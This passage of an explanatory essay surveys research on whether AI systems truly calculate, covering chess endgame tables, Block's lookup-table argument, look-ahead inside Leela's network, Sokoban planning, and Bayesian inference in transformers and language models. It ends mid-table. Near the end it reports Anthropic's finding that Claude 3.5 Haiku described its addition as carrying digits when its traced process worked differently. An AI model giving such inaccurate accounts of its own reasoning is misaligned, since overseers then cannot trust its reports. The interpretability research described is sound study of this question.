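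This search covers fewer than 1,400 sequences of moves. In a typical position, with about 30 legal moves, looking three moves ahead for each side would cover about 730 million. Real engines therefore skip many sequences and rely on estimates where they stop searching.

The third program is a neural network, such as the one inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. Leela normally combines its network with a search, but the network can also play alone. It starts with a set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, describing what is on them. Fifteen layers of calculation then update these numbers, letting information pass between squares. The network then gives each legal move a probability, based on the numbers for the squares where the move starts and ends. Training adjusted the network's weights until its probabilities came close to the results of many searches.

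A well-trained network would also move the king to g6, but the steps above don't show whether it would do so by recognising a familiar pattern or by somehow working out the mate.

The programs would respond differently to a change in the rules. If stalemate counted as a win for the player who caused it, the best move would be rook to g7, which ends the game immediately. A search engine that prefers quick wins would find this move as soon as a programmer changed the score for stalemate. The table would still give king to g6 until someone rebuilt it, and the network would probably still choose king to g6 until someone retrained it. Like the transfer test for perception, the rule change shows whether a system can combine a new fact with what it already has.

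### Block's stored list

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block used an imaginary table to argue that a system's behaviour isn't enough to determine whether it is intelligent. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason, not being clever. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The view Block opposed improves on this test because it doesn't depend on how gullible the judge is.

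Block imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always responds sensibly. When someone types a sentence, a machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. It repeats this after every remark. The machine can respond sensibly to anything, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

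Block also tells a story about a man who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Anyone who finds this out stops treating the man's moves as evidence of his intelligence. Block argues that people already consider the process when they judge intelligence, so he isn't giving the word a new meaning. He also doesn't require a machine to think as humans do, and he allows that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours.

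An endgame table is a real device of this kind. In the positions it covers, it plays better than any human champion, yet nobody who knew how it chose its moves would say that it was thinking about them. This supports Block on a small scale. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. The table seems to support this reply too, because its behaviour reveals its lack of intelligence when the rules change. But Block's machine has an answer ready for everything a judge could type in an hour, including questions about new rules. Similarly, someone could build a chess table for each of a thousand sets of rules, so a change of conditions reveals this lack only if the table's builders didn't prepare for it.

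### Dennett's reply

In 1971 Daniel Dennett used a chess computer to distinguish three ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance is to work out what the computer's circuits will do. The design stance is to rely on how the program is supposed to work. The intentional stance is to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position, and to predict that it will make the best move. An opponent of a strong program usually has to take the intentional stance, because the other two require too much work.

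Dennett later argued that a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. His claim goes further than revealed preference in economics, which uses a utility function only to summarise choices. By his test, the endgame table seems to have beliefs and desires, because someone who assumes that it wants to give checkmate and that it knows the quickest way will predict its moves perfectly.

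Block reports that in 1978 Dennett objected to an early version of his argument because it ignored exponential explosion, where each further step of a task multiplies the resources it needs. Block himself calculates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Dennett favoured an amended definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids such an explosion. A stored list of conversations does not meet this definition. Dennett remained dismissive of the example, and a passage quoted in the essay *GAZP vs. GLUT* calls it Block's "Giant Lookup Table fantasy".

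Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He adds that the amendment concedes his point, because it places a condition on the internal process. He also finds the condition ambiguous. A compact enough list might meet it if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, but if the system has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify either, because human thinking may also only postpone it.

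Block is right that the amended definition is no longer purely about behaviour. But Dennett's objection still matters to anyone who has to decide what a real system is doing. A list of moves can cover endings with seven pieces but not the whole game, so a program that plays well from the opening onwards must be using a method that needs less storage than a full list. It could be using search, rules of thumb or both.

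### Does calculation in the past count?

Block says that his machine shows only its programmers' intelligence, because if it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of the pun. This reason doesn't apply to an endgame table, because nobody thought of its moves. The programmers wrote a procedure for working backwards, and a computer carried it out. In a footnote, Block gives a different reason, which does apply to the table because it doesn't depend on how the list was made. He says his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, because what it does with its list is so elementary.

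How the table was made affects whether it is a case of rational calculation. *GAZP vs. GLUT* points out that a programmer who needs the products of numbers from 1 to 100 can write a procedure that multiplies them each time, or compute all 10,000 answers in advance and store them. In the second case, the multiplication is done before the program runs. Similarly, a traveller who works out the best route in the evening and follows her notes the next morning has calculated, even though she does no calculating on the way.

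If the system includes the computer that built the table, rational calculation is true of it, because that computer compared the results of every legal move, as the definition of perfect play requires. If the system is just the program that looks up moves, only rational description is true of it. The rabbit that runs from a rustle differs from both, since its reflex could have evolved without anything working out the best response.

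Past calculation therefore helps explain why the table's moves are perfect. But the table keeps only the resulting moves, so that calculation doesn't help it cope with a new rule. The traveller can revise her route if she finds a road closed, because she still has the map and her reasons for choosing the route.

### Strong play without explicit search

A network trained on the results of an engine's calculations is a less clear case. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million human games from the website Lichess. They had the search-based chess engine Stockfish 16 spend a twentieth of a second on every legal move in every position, estimating the chance of winning after each one. This produced about 15 billion estimates and would have taken one computer about 24 years. They then trained networks to predict the estimates. The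 largest had 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without trying out any replies.

This network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which the researchers describe as grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each of which required the whole sequence of moves. Stockfish solved 99.8% with the time limit the researchers used to make the training data. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the network cannot have solved most of them by remembering the answers. "Amortized" in the title means that the program does its calculation in advance, as a table does. Unlike a table, it can apply the results to positions that were not in its training data.

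Against other programs, the same network was rated only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons. People tend to resign lost games and programs don't, the ratings of the two groups may not be comparable, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

The network also had trouble finishing games. Stockfish's estimates treated every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however long it took. In the ending with the rook on a7, 19 of the 21 moves would probably have received the same top score, so the network would have had no basis for choosing the mate in two. It could switch from one winning plan to another at every turn because it had no memory of its earlier moves. In one game, a smaller version chose a mate in five over a mate in three. The researchers addressed this by consulting Stockfish, but only when all of the network's top five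 moves seemed to be winning. They also had to add a check for moves that would repeat a position for the third time, which makes the game a draw. The network had both kinds of help when it earned its rating of 2895.

Other networks do well in positions where search can struggle. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes one that finds the only drawing move in a fortress, a position that the stronger side can never break into. An engine that looks a fixed distance ahead may keep scoring such a position as a win for the stronger side, because its search never reaches a point where the attempt to break in has clearly failed.

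A program that doesn't search explicitly may still look ahead inside its network. Ruoss and colleagues found that networks with 8 or 16 layers solved far more puzzles than equally large ones with 2 or 4. They note that a deeper network could carry out more calculation steps in sequence. But extra layers might also help it recognise more complicated patterns, so the result is only weak evidence of looking ahead.

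### Finding future moves inside a network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such a calculation in Leela's network. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve but a weaker network could not, because rules of thumb were less likely to be enough for these puzzles. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. They reasoned that if the network looks ahead, it might store information about the rook's later move in its activations for the h4 square.

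They tested this with an intervention called activation patching. The ending with the rook on a7 can show how it works:

1. The researchers run the network on the original position and record the probability it gives to king to g6.
2. They run it on a slightly different position, for example with a black bishop on g2. The bishop could capture the rook on a8, so the mate no longer works.
3. They run it on the original position again, but at one layer they replace the numbers for one square, such as a8, with the numbers from the second position.
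4. They let the network finish and see whether the probability of king to g6 has fallen.

If it has, the network was using information stored on a8, a square that matters only later in the winning line. Jenner and colleagues measured such effects in log odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability of the correct move. At the tenth layer, patching the square of White's next move but one lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Even the most influential of the other squares lowered them by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%. (That comparison left out the square of the first move and the square where the two positions differed.)

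They also found a connection that carries information from the square of White's later move back to the square of the first. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting a single number in this connection to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. Removing the 4,095 other numbers in the same part of the network had a much smaller effect.

Finally, they trained a probe to predict White's later move from the network's internal activity, and it was right 92% of the time. A probe can succeed because it has learned to solve the problem itself, so they trained another on a network with random weights. That one was right only 15% of the time, so most of the information must have come from the trained network. Unlike a probe, patching can show that the network uses the information, but it can miss information spread over many places in the network.

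Together, these results are good evidence that the network sometimes looks ahead, but they don't show that it does what a search-based chess engine does. Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. They also found no comparable effect for the square of Black's reply, though a player who searches has to consider what the opponent will do. The reply may have been obvious in most of their puzzles.

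Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, went further on both points. In 609 puzzles with two good lines, interfering with the squares of one line often made the network choose the other, as expected if it represented both. Probes could also detect Black's replies, although patching again found no clear sign that the network used them directly. Cruz found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both sides, but those of the seventh were weak. The results also depended heavily on the type of position. The connection Jenner and colleagues discovered mattered most when Black captured the piece that White had just moved, and much less in other puzzles. The network therefore seems to have several specialised ways of looking ahead, whereas a search engine applies one procedure to every position.

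### Plans for pushing boxes

Researchers have found clearer signs of a planning procedure in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push may make the puzzle impossible to finish. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a recurrent network, which carries its internal activity over from one step to the next. They found a representation of its plan that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead and influenced what it did. The plan became longer and better over the first few steps. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a puzzle, which gave it more time to compute before it had to push a box. They showed that training rewarded this habit.

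Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out part of the procedure. Certain parts of the network's memory each correspond to a direction, and high activity at a square in one of them means that a box on that square will go in that direction. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, and suppresses them at obstacles. So it works forwards like a chess engine searching through moves and backwards like the builder of an endgame table. It learned to do this by trial and error from rewards, without a built-in model of what its moves would do, but its connections came to encode how each push changes a box's position.

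This is stronger evidence of calculation than a successful probe, because it identifies the steps that build a plan as well as traces of the finished plan. Taufeeque and colleagues also extended the 2024 network to puzzles much larger than those it had trained on. A procedure that builds paths square by square could work on those puzzles, while a table of remembered solutions would not.

### When the network overrules its own solution

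Finding a calculation inside a network does not show that the network acts on it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied which move Leela's network would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final layer chose another. The network solved 23,601 other puzzles that met the same difficulty criteria.

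The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the square of White's later move had a large effect, and a probe could identify that move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But 87% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a general preference for safe play. To test this, they changed the activity near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it newly solved 519 and newly failed 129.

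The late layers improve play in ordinary games. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the version without the last layer 1670. A preference for safety probably helps in most positions and hurts in the few where a sacrifice wins. The network therefore combines look-ahead with rules of thumb, which sometimes override correct look-ahead.

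In the forgotten puzzles, a process in the network finds the winning move but the network plays a different one, so someone who saw only its moves would conclude that it had missed the winning line. Block's machine is the opposite case, because it gives right answers without any intelligent process. When the researchers asked the network to evaluate the positions after both moves, it judged the position after the winning move to be better in 97% of cases. A player's rating measures how often it succeeds, so it can't distinguish a failure to find a move from a failure to play it, or identify the process behind a success. Jenner and colleagues note that the network Ruoss trained is about as strong as Leela's and has a similar structure. They think it may also have learned to look ahead, but someone would have to run the same kinds of experiment on it to find out.

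## Small transformers that match Bayes' rule

Researchers can train a network on a problem small enough that they can calculate the Bayesian answer at every step, then compare the network's answers with the Bayesian ones. This comparison is more exact than those available for chess, where nobody can calculate perfect play for a whole game and researchers can only compare a network with other players or with an engine's estimates. Some transformers trained on these small problems match Bayes' rule to within a few thousandths of a bit. Transformers are the type of network behind large language models, and they use a mechanism called attention, which lets each position in a sequence draw on information from earlier positions.

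### Why learning to predict leads towards Bayes' rule

A network that predicts a sequence assigns a probability to each symbol that might come next. Training penalises it by the cross-entropy loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the symbol that came next. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2 and 3 bits if it was 1/8.

Suppose a program picks either a fair coin or a two-headed coin, with equal odds, and tosses it repeatedly. The first toss comes up heads. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the two-headed coin is now 2/3, so the next toss has a 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6 chance of heads. A network that gives heads a probability of q has an expected loss of

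−(5/6) × log₂ q − (1/6) × log₂(1 − q)

This comes to 1 bit if q is 1/2 and 1.12 bits if q is 0.99. The minimum is 0.65 bits, when q is 5/6. Statisticians call 5/6 the posterior predictive probability, because it averages the predictions of the hypotheses, weighted by their posteriors:

P(next | so far) = Σ P(next | H, so far) × P(H | so far), summed over the hypotheses H

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) proves that the posterior predictive distribution has the lowest expected cross-entropy loss of any predictor. The extra loss from using other probabilities is the KL divergence, which researchers use to measure how far a network is from the Bayesian answer. In the example, it is 0.35 bits for a network that always outputs 1/2.

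The theorem identifies the target of training, but it assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach that target. It also does not specify how the network computes its predictions. A network could arrive at 5/6 by recording how often a second head followed a first one in training, without representing the two coins.

### Two tasks with known answers

Agarwal and colleagues call their tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels". In one, each sequence uses a new random one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols onto 20 outputs. The network reads a series of input-output pairs and has to predict each output before it appears. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings, so the network can't have memorised the ones in the test.

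No input comes up twice, and no two inputs share an output. After 12 pairs, 8 outputs remain, and by Bayes' rule each has a probability of 1/8. The uncertainty is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The next pair leaves 7 outputs and lowers the uncertainty to 2.81 bits. Early pairs lower it less. The first lowers it only from 4.32 bits to 4.25.

Over 2,000 new mappings, a transformer with 2.67 million parameters came within 0.003 bits of the correct uncertainty on average. A network could have the right uncertainty but the wrong answers, for example by spreading its probability evenly over eight outputs that were already used. The researchers therefore also compared the probabilities themselves. The transformer's probability for any group of outputs was off by no more than about 2.7 percentage points on average.

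The other main task uses a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between states an observer can't see and emits a symbol at each step. To track the state, the observer has to account for a possible change of state before using each new symbol. Suppose the rabbit has just heard a rustle, so the probability that a fox is nearby is 31%. Over the next minute, a fox that is nearby stays with probability 0.7, and one that is away arrives with probability 0.1. This lowers the probability to 28% before any new evidence. Another rustle would then raise it to 61%, and silence would lower it to 9%.

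The experiment used five states and five symbols. Each sequence had its own probabilities, and a header at the start described them. A transformer with 2.68 million parameters trained on sequences with 20 predictions. At that length, its uncertainty was off by an average of 0.000075 bits. The error rose to 0.0125 bits with 30 predictions and 0.0288 bits with 50, growing gradually without a jump where the training length ended.

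The paper describes this task in one place as predicting the next symbol and in another as giving the probabilities of the hidden states. The cross-entropy argument applies to both, but a network trained on the states has less to learn on its own.

Agarwal and colleagues also trained other types of network. An LSTM reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. Mamba does the same, but the current symbol has more control over what the memory keeps. A plain feedforward network receives the whole sequence at once and has neither memory nor attention. In another task, which tested recall, a network received pairs of symbols and later had to output the partner of one of them.

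| Network | Error on the mapping task (bits) | Error on the hidden-state task (bits) | Correct on the recall task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward | 1.85 | 0.40 | – |

The researchers conclude that Bayesian inference has several components, and that each type of network can learn some of them. The mapping task requires only a record of the used outputs, which an LSTM can keep. The hidden-state task also requires the network to revise its probabilities as the process moves between states. The results depend on training details as well as the type of network. The transformer in this comparison was roughly the same size as the one described above, but its error was about 650 times as large. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the more accurate transformer was optimised for the task.

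### Inference or crossing out

The question in the paper's abstract is whether networks perform "genuine probabilistic inference" or rely on heuristics that suit the task. On the mapping task, the simple heuristic of crossing out the used outputs and treating the rest as equally likely gives perfect answers. A full Bayesian calculation starts with all possible mappings and removes those that conflict with the evidence. After 12 pairs, 8! = 40,320 mappings remain. Each of the eight unused outputs is the answer in 7! = 5,040 of them, so each has a probability of 1/8. Counting the unused outputs gives the same probability without considering any mappings.

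The two methods give the same results after any number of pairs, so accuracy on this task can't show which one a network uses. Crossing out is an efficient way to do the Bayesian calculation, but only because every mapping is equally likely, and a network that crosses out doesn't need to represent that fact.

Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, removed this symmetry. They used the numbers 0 to 15. Half of their mappings were random, and half were shifts, which add the same amount to every number and start again from 0 after 15. Suppose 2 goes to 5 and 7 goes to 10. If the mapping is a shift, the first pair shows that it adds 3, so 7 must go to 10. A random mapping that sends 2 to 5 has only a 1 in 15 chance of sending 7 to 10. The probability of a shift is therefore 15/16, or 94%. If the next input is 11, Bayes' rule gives 14 a probability of about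 94%, while crossing out gives it 1/14, or 7%.

A transformer with 2.8 million parameters came within 0.12 bits of the Bayesian uncertainty on this task, so it was doing more than crossing out. But when the researchers replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols, whose order changed with every sequence and appeared in a header, its error was 1.28 bits. Networks up to 112 times as large failed too. The Bayesian answer does not depend on what the symbols are called, so this failure shows a limit of the procedure the networks learned. The networks did well with arbitrary symbols when the special mappings swapped symbols in pairs, so that if A goes to F, F goes to A. A network can check this by matching symbols, but to recognise a shift, it has to combine the header with arithmetic.

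Even success with shifts has a simpler explanation than a general ability to apply Bayes' rule. A network could learn a short table with separate entries for how confident to be after two matching pairs, after three, and so on.

The hidden-state task is a better test than the original mapping task because it can't be solved by crossing out. The probabilities differ in every sequence, and the correct answer changes with each symbol. A table of answers would be impossibly large, and a crude rule of thumb would be unlikely to come within 0.000075 bits.

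One control experiment shows why the longer sequences matter. Agarwal and colleagues trained a version of the transformer without attention in its top two layers. With 20 predictions, its average error was only about 0.0016 bits, so it would have appeared to match Bayes' rule in a test of that length. With 50 predictions, its error was 1.79 bits, when the uncertainty about five states can be at most 2.32 bits. The full transformer must have learned something more general, but not exactly Bayes' rule, because its error also grew several hundredfold between 20 and 50 predictions.

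Another control is less informative. Renumbering the hidden states did not change the network's accuracy. But the researchers had generated the processes at random, treating all states alike, so a renumbered process was still typical of those the network had trained on.

Agarwal and colleagues also looked inside the networks. In the first layer of the mapping network, the symbols had nearly perpendicular directions, which keeps them separate. In deeper layers, attention narrowed to the remaining options, and late in training the network's internal states fell along a curve ordered by how much uncertainty was left. They interpret this as Bayesian elimination. But a network that simply crossed out used symbols could have the same geometry, because it would also need to keep the symbols separate, attend to the unused ones and register how many were left. Removing any layer greatly increased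 the error, so each layer is needed, but this doesn't show what the layers compute.

The clearest evidence on the hidden-state task comes from Mamba, whose final activity formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. The clusters are strong evidence that the network distinguishes the states, but they do not show how it updates its probabilities or whether it uses the clusters to make predictions.

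Much of the paper uses mechanistic language, but the researchers define their central claim as "a statement about the input-output function". By that definition, they have shown that a rational description fits these networks unusually precisely.

### Belief states inside a network

An observer of a hidden Markov model can summarise everything useful she has seen so far in her current probabilities for the hidden states, which researchers call her belief state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in small transformers trained only to predict the next symbol.

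Their first process had three hidden states, so a belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1 and can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The belief states that an ideal observer could reach form a fractal there. The researchers trained a probe to predict the correct belief state from the network's activity, and its predictions closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the belief states so that each was paired with the wrong sequence, which means it was not simply an artifact of the probe.

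For this process, the belief state and the probabilities of the next symbol carry the same information, so the result doesn't show that the network represents anything more than its next prediction. The two carry different information in a second process, which produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. After seeing the first bit, an observer who knows her place in this cycle gives 0 and 1 equal chances of coming next, whichever bit she saw. But she has to remember that bit to predict the third, and a network that kept only its probabilities for the next symbol would lose it.

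Shai and colleagues found that distances between belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them. Distances between next-symbol probabilities explained only 31%. The network therefore keeps information it will need later. The researchers say they did not test whether the network performs Bayesian updates. They also mention a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand, which solves this second task perfectly without laying out its belief states in this way.

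As *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out, Shai and colleagues did not test whether changing activity along the directions they had found would change the network's predictions. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a similar intervention on a transformer that predicts the behaviour of interacting agents. The researchers replaced its representation of the current belief state with one from a different sequence. The transformer then predicted the next symbol of the other sequence almost as well as it normally predicts the next symbol of the sequence it is given, and partial replacement produced intermediate predictions. A realist about Bayesian models could cite this as evidence that some internal state functions as a set of probabilities.

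How a transformer reaches its belief states is a separate question. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply one symbol at a time, with each posterior serving as the next prior, but a layer of attention handles all the earlier symbols at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied a small transformer with one layer and worked out what its attention does. It starts from the probabilities that hold before any evidence and adds a separate correction for each symbol, with smaller corrections for older symbols:

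P(state) + Σ [P(state | symbol) − P(state)], summed over the symbols so far

This sum gives the wrong probabilities in the rabbit example. If the fox stays where it is all morning, a single rustle raises its probability from 10% to 31%, a correction of about 21 points. Adding that correction for each rustle would give 52% after two rustles, while Bayes' rule gives 64%, and an impossible 114% after five.

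The transformer's activity after attention forms a different pattern from the belief states of an ideal observer. The rest of the layer then transforms it into a close match. The network therefore seems to reach Bayesian beliefs by making an approximate calculation and then correcting it. This is more than rational description, since the steps represent hidden states and combine evidence about them. But the network does not apply Bayes' rule once per symbol.

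### How closely large language models update

These small transformers were trained on a single task. For large language models, the easiest comparison is with people on textbook problems. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) reused experiments in which people saw balls drawn from one of two bingo cages and judged which cage the balls came from. The participants knew what each cage contained and how likely it was to be chosen.

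For example, suppose that two-thirds of the balls in cage A and half of the balls in cage B are red. The experimenter rolls a die and uses cage A if it shows 1 or 2, and cage B otherwise. She then draws six balls, putting each one back before the next draw, and gets four reds. The sample has the same proportion of reds as cage A, and it is 1.4 times as likely to come from A as from B. But B was twice as likely to be chosen, so the probability of A is only 41%.

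The researchers defined efficiency as the chance of choosing the right cage divided by the chance of doing so by following Bayes' rule. Someone who chose A in the example would be 41/59, or about 70%, efficient. People averaged more than 96% in both sets of experiments. GPT-3.5 was 12.1% less efficient than people in one set and 21.9% less in the other, GPT-4 was about as efficient as people, and GPT-4o was 1% and 3.5% more efficient. In a limited test, o1's efficiency was close to 100%. OpenAI has since replaced all of these models.

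The models' written answers suggest that GPT-3.5 often ignored how likely each cage was to be chosen, while GPT-4 generally recognised that Bayes' rule applied but made algebra mistakes. Bayes' rule is standard in statistics textbooks, and a problem that supplies all the numbers is an obvious place to use it. High scores are therefore weak evidence of how a model updates when nobody has set out the problem for it.

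Researchers don't know a language model's prior, so in 2024 the statisticians Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes proposed using the martingale property, which holds for any prior. It says that a Bayesian's current prediction equals the average of her possible predictions after the next observation, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. In the coin example, she gives heads a probability of 5/6 after one head. If the next toss is heads, this rises to 9/10. If it is tails, the coin must be fair, so the probability falls to 1/2. The weighted average is 5/6 × 9/10 + 1/6 × 1/2 = 5/6.

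Someone whose predictions don't average out this way can't be updating any prior by Bayes' rule. Passing this test is less informative, because a forecaster who says 5/6 whatever happens also passes, just as the shopper who always spends half her money on apples gets a perfect score for consistency. Researchers who cite this work treat it as a challenge to the common view that language models learn from examples in a prompt by approximately Bayesian inference.

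Dalal and colleagues gave current language models the same kind of problem they had given their small transformers. The language models behaved broadly like Bayesians, but their calibration was about 55 times worse than a small network trained for the task. The researchers had to estimate the language models' probabilities from small samples of answers or from the five most likely next tokens, and they describe the 55-fold figure as "directional rather than exact".

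Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked inside six openly available language models. They prompted each with 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model, without explanation, and did this for 40 such processes, 30 of them invented for the study. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. By then, Qwen3.5-9B was typically about as accurate as a predictor that knows the process but uses only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues stress that a rule based on a few recent letters could therefore explain this accuracy without any belief state.

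The models' internal activity contained more information than such a rule would need. Probes recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. For most of the processes, they recovered more about the belief states than the next-letter probabilities could explain. When the researchers replaced the belief state at the last ten positions, the models' predictions moved towards those the new belief implied. When they did this in later layers, the predictions matched the new belief about as accurately as an unaltered model's predictions match its own. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

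This is the best evidence so far that a general-purpose language model tracks hidden states and uses the result, but the researchers selected processes that the models could predict well. And the intervention may have worked only by changing the probabilities of the next letter, which a belief state also determines.

### Training on a Bayesian's answers

Developers can also teach a language model to update on new evidence. Linlu Qiu and colleagues devised a task in which a model recommends one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds and learns after each round which flight the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the model has to infer how much the user cares about each feature. An ideal Bayesian assistant assigns a probability to every possible set of preferences, updates these probabilities after each round and recommends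 the flight with the highest expected utility.

Qiu and colleagues further trained two versions of a language model on this task. One learned from the flights that users actually preferred, and the other from the ideal assistant's recommendations, which were sometimes wrong. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that the version trained on recommendations agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on users' preferred flights. The original model was close to chance (33%).

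Correct answers were worse training data than the assistant's recommendations because, early on, the user's choice depends on preferences that nobody could yet infer, whereas the assistant's recommendation depends only on the evidence so far. With unlimited data, the chance variation in users' choices would average out, as the cross-entropy theorem implies, but with a limited number of examples it can distort what the model learns.

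The Bayesian-trained model's mistakes also resembled a Bayesian's. When it was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to the assistant's last choice. For the other model, the figures were 48% and 26%.

Tsvilodub and colleagues trained probes to recover beliefs about the user from the models' internal states. The probes found such beliefs in both models, though the Bayesian-trained model's were closer to the ideal. The researchers then inserted new beliefs and checked whether the recommendations changed or stayed the same as they should. The Bayesian-trained model scored 77% on this test and the other model scored 52%, where chance is about 50%. Inserting a random pattern of the same strength barely affected the recommendations.

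They also passed each model's decoded beliefs to a program that calculated expected utilities exactly. For the Bayesian-trained model, this raised agreement with the ideal assistant only from 84% to 86%, so the model was already using its beliefs nearly as well as possible. For the other model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%. That model had information about the user that it wasn't using, much as Leela's network sometimes finds a winning sacrifice but plays a different move.

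Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that even the Bayesian-trained model is "not a genuine Bayesian decision maker", because its beliefs are imperfect and only partly control its recommendations. Changing these beliefs at a single position and layer had no effect, and the researchers had to intervene at about 33 positions across eight layers. In an exploratory test, they restricted how information could flow inside the model. Agreement fell from 84% to 56% when the model could only pass its conclusions from one round to the next, and to 68% when it could only gather the evidence from all the rounds at once. The model seems to rely more on the second method, like the small transformer that Piotrowski and colleagues studied, but it needs more than either method alone.

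## Language models that write out their steps

Starlings and chess networks can't explain how they reach their results, so researchers have to study their behaviour or look inside them. A language model can write an explanation, either before it answers or afterwards if asked. The explanation may be part of the process that produces the answer, or only a plausible story about that process. Addition is a good place to start, because nobody disputes the correct answer and children learn a standard procedure for reaching it.

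### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other connects the last digits, 6 and 9, to a sum that ends in 5, as if from a memorised addition table. Together the two paths give 95.

Neither path carries a one. Carrying is unnecessary because the rough path only has to select among the numbers that end in 5, and the nearest to 92 is 95. This method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. With an estimate of 89, the model would answer 85.

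When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is a good description of what people do, but when the researchers traced the model's calculation in this conversation, they found the same two paths. They point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process that adjusted its weights.

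The last-digit path also works outside arithmetic exercises. To complete a reference to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, the model has to add 36 to 1959, and it uses the same component that connects the last digits 6 and 9 to 5. When the researchers replaced that component with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate result: given (4 + 5) × 3, it represents the 9 internally and answers 27. This kind of flexibility separated a person who uses modus ponens from a thermostat, although the tracing method captures only part of what the model does.

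### Many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a less orderly process when four openly available models, including two versions of Llama 3, added, subtracted, multiplied or divided two numbers. The researchers identified the neurons that mattered most by patching activity from one problem into another. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to produce correct answers, and 91% of these responded to a recognisable pattern in the numbers. One neuron, for example, was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range.

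No single rule of this kind identifies the answer, but several together can. Here is an invented example for 226 − 68, in which each rule adds one point to the answers that fit it:

| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
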